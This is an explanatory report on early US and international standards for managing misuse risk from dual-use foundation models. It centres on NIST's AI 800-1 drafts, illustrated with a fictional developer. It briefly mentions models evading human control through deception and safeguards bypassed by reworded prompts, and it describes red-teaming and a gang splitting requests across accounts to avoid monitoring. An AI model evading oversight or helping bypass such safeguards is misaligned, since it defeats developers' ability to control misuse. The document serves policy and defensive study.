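# Early standards and government guidance on dual-use foundation model risk

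## What would it take for frontier model risk to be ready for a standard?

Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be used for many different tasks. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and industry groups have tried to write down how developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, should assess and manage serious risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Much of what they have written is advice. A standard is more demanding because a recognised body has to approve it and many parties have to agree to it. People disagree about whether anyone knows enough about frontier models to write a good one.

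### What a dual-use foundation model is

The term "dual-use foundation model", which is central to the American texts, comes from the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). A model qualifies under the order if it meets all of these conditions. Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learned by predicting parts of its training data without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It applies across a wide range of contexts. And it performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

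The order gives three examples of such tasks. Two involve people with bad intentions: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The third is evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. This could happen without a malicious user, so the definition covers more than misuse risk, which is the probability and severity of harm from someone deliberately using a model to cause it.

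A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities. The definition therefore depends on what the model can do, and training the model to refuse does not remove it from the category.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, after the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had acted on it. The order had given NIST, which develops measurements and technical guidelines, 270 days to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". The guidance was therefore meant from the start to be a first step towards standards.

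### Four kinds of text

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) uses the ISO/IEC Guide 2 definition of a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Most texts on frontier model risk don't meet this definition, though people often use "standard" loosely for any respectable document about good practice.

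| Kind of text | Who writes it | Who may object | What force it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A government body or other organisation, on its own authority | Anyone, if the body publishes a draft for comment; the body decides what to do with the comments | Voluntary, unless a law says otherwise |
| Industry issue brief | An association of companies | Chiefly the association's members | None beyond what members choose to do |
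| Consensus standard | Experts in a committee of a recognised body | National standards bodies, by vote; approved outside organisations, by comment | Voluntary, unless a law or contract relies on it |
| Harmonised standard | European standards organisations, at the European Commission's request | National standards bodies, by vote; later, EU member states and the European Parliament, by formal objection | Voluntary, but following it gives a presumption of compliance with the law once the EU's Official Journal cites it |

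NIST's AI 800-1, on misuse risk, is guidance and so far exists in two public drafts. The later draft is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The institute, a centre at NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Industry briefs come mainly from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The EU has extended its system of harmonised standards to general-purpose AI models.

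Guidance is more open than a standard in one respect. An individual academic can write to NIST about a draft, but has no vote on an international standard and has to work through a national body or an organisation with formal ties to the committee. The committee, however, must respond to every comment it receives.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards together. Their members are national standards bodies. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the route in the latest edition of their joint *Directives*, the first with a single procedure for both organisations:

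1. **Preliminary stage.** This stage is optional. A committee can study a subject here while the technology is too immature for target dates. The item lapses if it has not become a proposal within 24 months.
2. **Proposal.** Committee members vote, normally over twelve weeks. The proposal needs two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least four or five of those members, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to do the work.
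3. **Preparatory stage.** The experts write a working draft and continue until they agree on it.
4. **Committee stage.** Members comment on a committee draft for eight to sixteen weeks. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus. Committees may skip this stage.
5. **Enquiry.** All national bodies vote over twelve weeks. Two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
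6. **Approval.** A final draft goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds and no further technical changes. An enquiry draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.
7. **Publication.** The central office publishes the standard within six weeks.

The double threshold gives weight to countries that take no active part in the committee. Suppose 30 participating members split 20 to 10 in favour and 10 other national bodies also vote. If all 10 vote yes, the draft passes with exactly a quarter of the votes against, but if one votes no, it fails.

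The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Although that is a long time in this field, it leaves little time to settle a hard question of measurement.

In a standards committee, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take all views into account. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is sustained and must try in good faith to resolve it, but objectors have no veto. Since consensus is a finding about the committee's members, they could reach it on a test that does not work.

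ISO and IEC also publish documents for subjects that are not ready for a full standard. A committee may issue a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or when a draft standard has failed to win approval. A Technical Specification needs a two-thirds vote and can contain requirements. Committees may publish competing specifications with different technical solutions. ISO describes a Technical Specification as a document for immediate use and feedback that may later become a full standard. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need, passes by simple majority and lasts at most six years before the committee must convert it or let it lapse. A Technical Report also needs only a simple majority, and it contains information without requirements or recommendations.

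A committee's choice among these documents is imperfect evidence about readiness. The committee may pick a Technical Specification because the science is unsettled, or because the 36 months are running out.

### Five tests of readiness

NIST warned in its 2024 plan that a standard that tries to get ahead of the underlying science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". It sorted topics into three tiers by need, urgency, the effect of global involvement and technical maturity. It placed terminology, testing methods and risk-based management in the top tier, as urgently needed and ready, though it said some sub-topics needed more study. Six months later the U.S. AI Safety Institute described approaches to managing misuse risk as "still nascent". The two judgements are compatible, since general AI risk management can be ready for a standard while its application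 to frontier models is not, but this means readiness has to be assessed separately for each.

The five tests below are a working list with no official status. Each covers something that a standard for frontier model risk would need, and changes between drafts of a text provide evidence on each.

**Agreed terms.** Parties must mean the same thing by the words that define a text's scope. Signs of trouble are definitions that change between drafts, commenters who dispute the scope, and related texts that use different words for similar things. The American record has plenty of all three. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a new category, the "covered frontier model", based on cyber capabilities, and left agencies to define it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2026 President Trump told agencies to replace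 "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and a proposal for a new definition is due within 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. So far only the label has changed, which is poor evidence of scientific disagreement. The change could still cause trouble because federal wording may now drift from that of international standards, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* pointed out.

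One requirement is repeatable measurement. Two competent teams that test the same model for the same danger should get about the same answer, and that answer should be relevant to what happens outside the laboratory. ISO and IEC expect some projects to need this kind of check, because they pause the 36-month limit on developing a standard while laboratories compare results. A useful sign in a drafting history is whether the writers prescribe a method or fall back on a list of examples.

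The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that testers may lack a real attacker's time, resources or expertise, and that a realistic rehearsal may be dangerous or unethical. A model that looks dangerous on a simple test may not look so under more realistic conditions. Simple tests also have statistical problems. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explained that NIST AI 800-3 separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on the set is 80%. If those questions are a random sample, its accuracy on the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, which would make an 85% threshold hard to apply. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) described consistent standards for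 valid and reproducible results as still at an early stage.

**Agreed thresholds.** A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must act or must not proceed. The drafting record will show whether a text sets a threshold, leaves it to the developer, or dropped one along the way. The 2023 definition includes one loose number, tens of billions of parameters, but gives no measure for phrases such as "serious risk" and "substantially lowering". The institute later wrote that parameter counts and computing power have an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities, so the number is the easiest part of the definition to check but also the weakest. Order 14409 relies instead on a classified benchmarking process, which may be a better guide to danger, but outsiders cannot agree on a threshold they cannot see.

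A standard would need safeguards whose effect can be shown. Showing that a safeguard lowers the risk by a known amount is much harder than listing safeguards. The institute described safeguards as often underdeveloped and brittle, because a model that declines a harmful request will often comply after an adversary rewords it. Few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. A text ready to become a standard would specify what evidence a developer must produce, rather than list measures and let the developer choose among them in proportion to the risk.

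For frontier model risk to be ready for a standard, someone other than the developer must have the access, skill and standing to judge whether a requirement has been met. Two signs to watch are whether a draft requires, recommends or drops outside review, and whether commenters object on grounds of secrecy. Knowledge about weapons is scarce and closely guarded, so few outsiders could do the job. CAISI has been the strongest candidate in the United States. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. However, the Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

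A standard meant to ensure a safe outcome must pass all five tests, but one that requires only a procedure (write a plan, name a responsible person, keep records) could go ahead once people agree on terms and an auditor can check the paperwork. A fair objection to waiting is that requirements can push developers to make the measurements the science lacks. ISO and IEC already have a type of document that can accommodate this objection, the Technical Specification.

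### Other reasons a text can stall

Unsettled science, politics, staffing and commercial interest can all stall or weaken a text. Interested parties have good reason to blame the science, because that is the most respectable explanation.

Politics can speed up a text as well as stop it. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reports that the first draft of AI 800-1 came out on 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days that the order allowed. The date reflects that deadline and is not evidence about the science. The reverse happened in 2025, when the order behind the work was revoked and the institute was given a new name and mission. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), an opinion piece by a critic, points to CAISI's new role as industry's "primary point of contact" and its task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation.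 But it also notes that a working group proposed in November 2023 on society and technology had already become one on safety and security, which suggests the shift was not purely partisan. A change that follows an election or an order without a new technical argument is a sign of a political cause.

A staff shortage is harder to see from outside. Missed deadlines across unrelated projects and unanswered comments suggest one. At ISO and IEC, a shortage can also show up in the vote, because a proposal with ample support still fails if too few countries offer experts. A body that keeps publishing on related subjects probably has enough staff, so if it publishes nothing on one text, the cause is probably something else.

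Companies often argue for their commercial interests in scientific terms. Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, told NIST that it supported giving priority to topics with a body of science behind them and filling the gaps before writing standards. NIST takes the same position, and it is reasonable, but it would also suit a company that wanted no requirements for some years. ISO and IEC's voting rules make commercial motives harder to detect, because a negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, so even an objector with purely commercial reasons must give a technical one.

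The best check is to see who else makes the objection. The scientific explanation becomes much more plausible if academics and safety groups, who would not bear the cost of a requirement, identify the same missing measurement as the companies. It becomes somewhat less plausible if only those who would have to comply object, and they object more to the duty than to the method. Often there will be more than one cause.

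### The main texts by date

- **30 October 2023:** Executive Order 14110
- **26 July 2024:** NIST AI 800-1, first public draft; final versions of NIST AI 600-1, SP 800-218A and AI 100-5 (the plan on AI standards)
- **From 2024:** issue briefs of the Frontier Model Forum
- **January 2025:** NIST AI 800-1, second public draft
- **2025:** ISO/IEC 42005
- **January 2026:** NIST AI 800-2, first public draft
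- **February 2026:** NIST AI 800-3
- **2 June 2026:** Executive Order 14409
- **29 September 2026:** Executive Order 14434
- **16 October 2026:** *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, from NIST and two security agencies, as described in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*

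## What does NIST's misuse-risk guidance ask a developer to do?

In the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, released on 15 January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to start considering misuse before they train a model and to continue for as long as anyone can use it. NIST announced the draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which described the contents as voluntary best practices and invited comments until 15 March.

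The draft covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, from weapons and cyberattacks to sexual images of children or of real people who did not consent. It covers only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what a malicious person could already do with other tools. It excludes accidents and smaller specialist models, though the institute acknowledges that people can misuse those models too.

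The guidance is mainly for the companies that first build a model. It also includes a paragraph for each of eight other groups, from cloud providers to the general public. Platforms that host models, for example, can prohibit misuse in their terms of service and watch for violations.

### Four layers

Each of the seven objectives is an outcome to aim for, followed by practices, which are suggested ways to achieve it. Each practice has recommendations, which are details that often determine whether the practice works. It also has documentation, which gives examples of records that would show what the developer did. The draft has 20 practices and 94 recommendations.

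The sixth objective, on monitoring and responding to misuse, shows how the layers fit together. One of its practices is a bounty programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in a model. Under that practice, the guidance recommends looking at how software vendors run theirs. The documentation for this practice consists of the terms of the bounty and the procedure for submitting a flaw.

More than a quarter of the recommendations begin with "Consider". A developer may also replace any practice with one of its own, if it keeps similar records and explains why its method works at least as well. The documentation would be the easiest part for outsiders to check, but developers decide who sees it. They may keep some records inside the company and share sensitive ones only with national security authorities.

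A fictional example illustrates the seven objectives. Larkfield, a mid-sized AI company, is about to train a language model called L2. The model will write decent software and work through multi-step computer tasks, but it should be much less capable than a skilled attacker. The figures given for Larkfield below are also made up.

### Objective 1: identify potential misuse risk

Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do. It bases the forecast on proxy models, which are models already in use that probably have similar capabilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute prefers evidence from models that many people have used and studied. It also suggests looking at stronger and weaker models, because if a weaker model already causes problems, the new one should be tested for the same problems. Larkfield chooses its previous model, L1, and a rival's model that has been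 on sale for a year.

| | L1 | Rival's model | L2 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | Weaker | Good | As good as the rival's, perhaps better |
| Known misuse | A few clumsy frauds | Criminal gangs use it to research victims | At least as useful to gangs as the rival's |
| Attacks well-defended systems unaided | No | No | Unlikely |
| Confidence | High | Fairly high | Low, because L2 will use far more computing power than either |

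When a forecast is uncertain and might be too low, NIST recommends testing more often during development and planning more safeguards.

Next the developer writes threat profiles. A threat profile has four parts, and Larkfield's first one reads like this:

- **Actor:** a gang of modest skill that extorts money from mid-sized companies.
- **Task:** research on victims, meaning the collection of public information about a company and its staff.
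- **Use of the model:** gang members ask L2 to find and summarise material that they now gather partly by hand.
- **Harm:** the gang gets through more victims each year, and more companies lose money and working days.

The developer should also set out the whole chain of tasks that leads to the harm and say where the model helps. L2 helps the gang with research and perhaps with writing, but the gang still needs a way in and a way to collect the money. One capability can need several profiles, since a foreign intelligence service would use the same research for other purposes. Larkfield writes a second profile for a state and a third for someone who uses L2 to find unknown flaws in well-protected software.

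The developer should then assess how likely and how severe the harm in each profile is. For cyber misuse, the institute suggests starting from the losses that a type of crime causes now and estimating how much the model would increase them. Its example is a model that automates a task taking 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 25% more attacks (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

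Larkfield applies this to the gangs. An attack used to take them 100 hours, including 20 of research. The rival's model has already cut the total to 85 hours, and Larkfield expects L2 to cut it to 80. Such gangs cause losses of $300 million a year. The marginal risk is based on the drop from 85 hours to 80, which gives about 6% more attacks and $19 million a year in added losses. Ignoring the rival's model would mean using the drop from 100 hours to 80, which would overstate the risk at 25% more attacks and $75 million a year.

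So the choice of baseline changes the answer fourfold. Comparing a new model with the tools already on the market is reasonable, since criminals can use those tools anyway. But if five companies, one after another, released models that each added 6.25% to the number of attacks, the total would rise by about 35%, though no single release would have looked alarming. The institute asks developers to update their estimates as evidence of real harm comes in, which helps, but it doesn't say when to reset the baseline.

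The calculation also depends on the assumption that gangs use every hour saved for more attacks of the same kind. The institute warns that the true effect could be smaller, because each extra victim may be harder to attack than the last, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract new criminals. It says there is no consensus yet on how to model this. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the size of the harm by the increase in its likelihood, using the judgement of several independent experts.

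Larkfield keeps the list of profiles, its reasons for choosing them, the assessment of each, and, where it can, a comparison of its past predictions with what proxy models later did. The comparison is valuable because it would show over time whether such forecasts are accurate. Larkfield decides which profiles belong on the list and whether to express the risk in numbers or words.

### Objective 2: plan to manage misuse risk

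The first draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked at this point for a risk threshold for each threat profile. In the second, the developer instead matches each worrying capability with the measures it would take. Larkfield's plan has three steps:

1. If L2 turns out no more useful to gangs than the rival's model, Larkfield trains it to refuse harmful requests and monitors accounts.
2. If L2 is clearly more useful, Larkfield also limits the version that can browse the web and run software by itself to customers whose identity it has checked.
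3. If L2 can carry out an attack from start to finish, only vetted security teams get it, and the general release waits.

Larkfield also has to weigh the risk against its own tolerance, which may reflect legal duties. It decides it can accept up to $30 million a year in added losses. The draft doesn't supply that figure or a way of reaching it, so a competitor could choose $300 million, document its reasons just as well, and follow the same practice.

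The records cover the criteria for choosing measures, the argument that those measures are adequate, the plan with its budget and timetable, and the concrete steps Larkfield will take if later tests show the measures are too weak. The institute also asks developers to plan the research needed to build safeguards, because some that they want to rely on may not exist yet.

### Objective 3: protect the model from unauthorised access

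This objective includes the words "if necessary" because only some models are dangerous enough to need special storage. It concerns theft, in which an intruder or a disloyal employee copies the model's weights (its parameters) or other information that would help someone rebuild it. Safeguards and monitoring must address the separate problem of customers who trick the model into a forbidden task.

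The gang in Larkfield's first threat profile would have little hope of stealing L2 and little reason to try, since it can rent a similar model. The foreign intelligence service poses a more serious risk of theft. A stolen copy would run without monitoring, and a capable thief could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Larkfield therefore keeps the weights on a small number of machines, requires two employees to approve any copy, and pays a security firm to try to break in. It documents the results and summarizes its security measures.

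The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers build a model that relies on confidentiality only when they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and that they adjust or halt development if they learn that the risk has grown. No other recommendation comes so close to a rule for stopping, though the developer decides what "sufficiently" means.

### Objective 4: measure the risk

The developer should measure what a model can do both during and after training. Testers should try to get the model's best performance by rewording prompts, giving it software tools or training it further on the task. If a real attacker could put more effort into this than the testers did, the developer should account for that when interpreting the results. The developer should also keep test questions out of the training data.

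Appendix C sorts possible tests along five lines, and Larkfield runs two that fall at nearly opposite ends. In the first, L2 looks for flaws in snippets of code, which is far easier than finding them in real software. The second is an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Larkfield recruits 40 people with about as much skill as the gang members and has them research a fictional company. Half use the tools already on the market, including the rival's model, and the other half use those tools plus L2 with its safeguards switched off.

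| What Appendix C classifies | Options | Snippet test | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Questions and answers; the same with tools; a computer system; exchanges with people; a physical setting; a simulation | Questions and answers | Exchanges with people, plus tools |
| Grading | A known right answer; a rubric applied by an expert or an AI; a measured effect on the environment | Known right answer | Rubric applied by experts |
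| Involvement of the model | The model alone; a person with the model | Model alone | Person with the model |
| Conclusion | Absolute performance on a realistic task; performance relative to another model or to people | Relative | Close to absolute |
| Relation to the misuse | Close match; safe substitute; one step of it; a task needing similar skills; a simpler task | Simpler task | Safe substitute |

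The last line has the most effect on what a result can prove. A task that closely matches the real one gives the best evidence but may be dangerous or illegal to set up. A safe substitute is as difficult without being dangerous. A task that only requires similar skills gives weaker evidence, and the institute would use a distantly related task only where a large error is acceptable.

### Why a cheap test can clear a model but not convict it

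Larkfield's snippet test takes very little effort to run, and L2 does badly on it. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software can surely find obvious ones in ten lines of code, so L2 almost certainly cannot do the harder task, and Larkfield can set the third threat profile aside. Larkfield would have learned little from a good score, since many harmless models can also find obvious flaws.

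Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, that all 10 pass an easy test, and that half of the 90 harmless ones pass it too. All 45 models that fail are harmless, but only 10 of the 55 that pass, or 18%, are dangerous. A pass is therefore a reason to test further. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to slower, more precise ones if the first are inconclusive or suggest a risk. Larkfield follows this order for the gang profile. L2 beats the rival's model on a simple quiz about research methods, but the result is inconclusive, so Larkfield pays for the uplift study.

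A simple test can clear a model only if the test is easier than the misuse, which is a matter of expert opinion, and the testers tried hard. Otherwise, the model may have failed only because the prompts were poor. Leaked test questions usually make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error. But if L2 is compared with a rival's model that had seen the answers when L2 had not, L2 would look weaker than it is.

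Cheap tests also become less useful as models improve. In its appendix on chemical and biological risk, NIST notes that tasks simpler than misuse often provide little information, because the best models already match human experts on them. Once every leading model does well on a test, the test can't show that any of them lacks a dangerous capability. Developers of the strongest models are therefore the first to need the expensive studies, whose methods are the least settled.

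In the uplift study, L2 unexpectedly saves people time on writing as well as research, and Larkfield now estimates that an attack would take a gang 75 hours instead of the 80 it had forecast.

The second practice under this objective is red-teaming, in which a group tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. The institute wants red teams with relevant skills, some independence from the developer and no incentive to fail. They should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If they have less time than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them an easier task or more access to the model. If they attempt a substitute for the real misuse, it must be no harder, because otherwise a failed attempt wouldn't be evidence that the real misuse would fail too. With L2's safeguards on, Larkfield's red team gets the figure back up to 80 hours.

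Larkfield records each test and its result, describes its methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and explains how the results bear on the threat profiles. It has to decide for itself how hard to test the model, when a result is inconclusive, and how closely 40 volunteers resemble a criminal gang.

### Objective 5: mitigate the risk before deployment

Larkfield now has to decide whether and how to release L2. It uses the same calculation as before to work out the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

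| Situation | Hours per attack | Added losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today, with the rival's model on sale | 85 | none |
| L2 as forecast before training | 80 | $19 million |
| L2 as tested, no safeguards | 75 | $40 million |
| L2 with refusals and account monitoring | 80 | $19 million |
| The same, with the tool-using version for verified customers only | 82 | $11 million |

With refusals and monitoring alone, Larkfield's estimate for L2 is $19 million, below its tolerance of $30 million. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests a margin of safety for what the tests may have missed. Attackers will have months to find weaknesses, while the red team had only days, and people will publish ways around the safeguards, so Larkfield decides to double its estimates. With refusals and monitoring alone, the estimate rises to about $38 million, which is above the tolerance. With the stricter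 release, it rises from $11 million to $22 million, so Larkfield goes ahead with the stricter release.

Doubling is Larkfield's own choice. The institute advises a larger margin when a risk is more severe or less certain, but gives no sizes. It defines the margin as the gap between the risk measured before release and the actual risk afterward, whereas engineers usually measure a margin against a limit, such as the load at which a beam breaks. The margin affects Larkfield's decision only because Larkfield had set a tolerance. A company that kept its tolerance vague could claim almost any margin it liked.

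A developer that cannot adequately manage the risk should determine whether to modify or delay the release. An appendix lists six kinds of mitigation: improving training, blocking attempted misuse, limiting access, staging the release, working with outside partners on real-world protections, and stopping development. On stopping development, the appendix says only that changing the development plan, including by delaying the model, "may be appropriate" if other safeguards are not enough.

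The calculation would change if Larkfield wanted to publish L2's weights for anyone to download. It could not monitor or recall those copies, and users could remove the refusals, so the relevant figure would be the $40 million for L2 without safeguards. NIST said it had revised the guidelines to make them proportionate and useful for developers of open models, but these developers can still use fewer of the listed mitigations. One they can use is releasing the model through a monitored service before publishing the weights.

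Larkfield records the safeguards, the evidence that they work, the level of access each release gives, and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable.

### Objective 6: monitor and respond to misuse

The five practices here are monitoring, incident response, channels for reporting problems, bounties, and legal protection for outside researchers. Larkfield runs automatic checks on how people use L2 and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests this partly because staff then see fewer users' conversations. Larkfield also writes down who does what in an emergency and promises not to sue or ban researchers who look for flaws in good faith and follow its disclosure rules.

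Four months after release, the checks reveal a gang that splits each job across dozens of accounts so that no single request looks suspicious. Larkfield closes the accounts and has its red team copy the method. The true figure turns out to be 79 hours per attack, or about $23 million a year. That is slightly more than the doubled estimate, so the gang has used up the margin of safety, but the risk is still under the tolerance. Larkfield tightens its checks. When it plans its next model, it will use L2 as the proxy model and add the gang's method to the new threat profile.

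The records consist of the published policies for researchers, summaries of the monitoring and response arrangements, and an internal list of known weaknesses in the company's tests and safeguards. Larkfield has to decide for itself how much monitoring is compatible with users' privacy.

### Objective 7: disclose misuse risk management practices

Larkfield publishes a transparency report and updates it with each major version of the model. The report explains how the company tested L2, what it found, and what businesses that build on L2 should do. It describes the safeguards in general terms, because a full description would help people get around them. Larkfield sends its threat profiles to other developers and reports the gang to a public database of AI incidents.

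The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to share at least as much detail with others in the supply chain as the documentation lists describe, though only "as appropriate". A company that followed this fully would tell other developers about its $30 million tolerance and how it chose that figure, but the public might see neither. There are sound reasons for withholding some details, but the developer decides when they apply, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it withheld a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

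### The two domain appendices

The guidance on the seven objectives is 14 pages long, the appendix on chemical and biological misuse is 16, and the appendix on cyber misuse is 12. Each appendix helps developers, deployers and outside evaluators apply the general guidance to its field, with parts on identifying, evaluating and managing the risk. Each part ends with a list of challenges, most of them paired with opportunities.

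The chemical and biological appendix gives the government a large role. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers, who know their models, work with public agencies, which know more about who might want chemical or biological weapons and what those people have tried before. The appendix also sorts capabilities into three groups by their balance of legitimate and harmful uses, so that developers can restrict access more tightly where harmful uses dominate. Much of its advice is about which findings to publish and which to share with only a few people.

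The cyber appendix can draw on more evidence. Testers can often measure the dangerous skill directly on isolated computers, and defenders already have ways of classifying attackers and estimating losses. The main difficulty is that the same request may come from a criminal or from someone protecting a company.

Both appendices carry a note that their section numbers and cross-references may not match the main text. Different people probably wrote the appendices and the main text at the same time, and the institute released the document five days before the administration changed.

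### Seven admitted challenges

The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists seven difficulties before it sets out the objectives. Foundation models have so many uses that developers cannot foresee every misuse, and Larkfield's three profiles cover only what its staff thought of. The model is also only one part of the risk, because causing harm usually takes a chain of tasks, some of them physical, and existing controls may matter more than anything the developer does.

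The remaining five challenges are that capabilities are hard to predict, testers cannot easily imitate real attackers, test results may not carry over to the real world, expertise is scarce, and safeguards are brittle and hard to judge. Larkfield ran into most of these too. Its forecast of 80 hours was wrong, and splitting a job across accounts defeated its safeguards.

In a footnote to the sentence that introduces the seven objectives, the institute acknowledges that some may be difficult to achieve fully with current science, and that in those cases the practices may mainly help a developer make progress towards them. It does not name these objectives, but measurement and mitigation are the most likely, since four of the seven challenges (imitating attackers, carrying results over to the real world, finding experts and judging safeguards) directly affect them. A developer could therefore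 carry out all 20 practices, keep every record, and still not know how dangerous its model is. That is tolerable in voluntary advice, but an auditor asked to certify that Larkfield had met the fourth objective would have no agreed threshold for doing so.

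## What did the first round of comments change in the NIST draft?

The first draft of NIST AI 800-1 was open for comment for 45 days, from 26 July to 9 September 2024. NIST reported feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The second draft, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute published four months after the comment period closed, gives developers much more help with assessing how dangerous a model is. But the institute also removed or softened much of its advice on what to do if a model is too dangerous, and it stopped asking for a risk threshold for each threat profile.

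### Who commented

Five researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, sent a long letter in their own names that supported the use of thresholds but called for a different kind. The letter also suggested new wording for more than a dozen passages (Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The fullest account of the companies' side is *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 member companies, some of which develop AI. SIIA called the draft a productive first step but worried that it asked for more than developers could yet do.

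Several groups were mainly concerned about open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. One was the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development. TechFreedom, a think tank, titled its press release *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), writing in a personal capacity, thought the institute had treated open-source AI as an afterthought. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the draft was written for the makers of closed models at big technology companies.

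The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, made four short requests in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Two groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI also commented. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wanted a different structure, which it explained in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted the focus on misuse but said that accidents and misaligned models would need guidance later.

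### The two drafts side by side

The revised draft kept all seven objectives in the same order but renamed them. It has 20 practices, down from 21, and 94 recommendations, up from 83. Most of the growth is in the first objective, on identifying risks, which went from 10 recommendations to 19. The third, on preventing theft, went from 13 to 9. Recommendations that begin with "Consider" rose from 18 to 26, or from 22% of the total to 28%.

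The changes that matter most concern decisions.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" | "Map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations" |
| Records for Practice 2.1 | The thresholds themselves | The criteria for choosing mitigations, and the argument that they are adequate |
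| Before developing a more dangerous model | Compare the predicted risk with the developer's risk tolerance | No such comparison |
| Objective 5 | Widen access only when risk is adequately managed and, at minimum, within tolerance | Decide on deployment according to the available safeguards and how well they work |
| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay the deployment |
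| Margin of safety | Between the estimated risk and the developer's tolerance | Between the estimated risk and the anticipated real-world risk |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Take independence into account, along with other factors |
| Who receives details of risk management | Independent people with the power to expose failings | Other developers and companies in the supply chain, "as appropriate" |

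### The threshold practice

In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile, based on how much the model would cut the cost of the malicious task, how many more people could carry it out, and how much bigger or better their attacks could become. It also asked developers to weigh the model's benefits against the harm.

Larkfield, the fictional developer with three threat profiles, would therefore have needed three thresholds. It could have used its tolerance of $30 million a year in added losses as the threshold for the extortion gang, but it would have needed another measure for the foreign intelligence service, because stolen secrets have no obvious price.

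This kind of threshold was weak. The institute proposed no values, so each company would choose its own. It also told developers to keep refining their thresholds, for example if expected benefits increased. If Larkfield's sales forecasts had improved, it could have raised its threshold to $45 million a week before release and still followed the advice. But it would have had to record the threshold, so anyone with access to the records could have asked why it had changed.

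Under the second draft, an outsider could follow all of Larkfield's reasoning about its mitigations without learning what level of risk would make it refuse to release the model.

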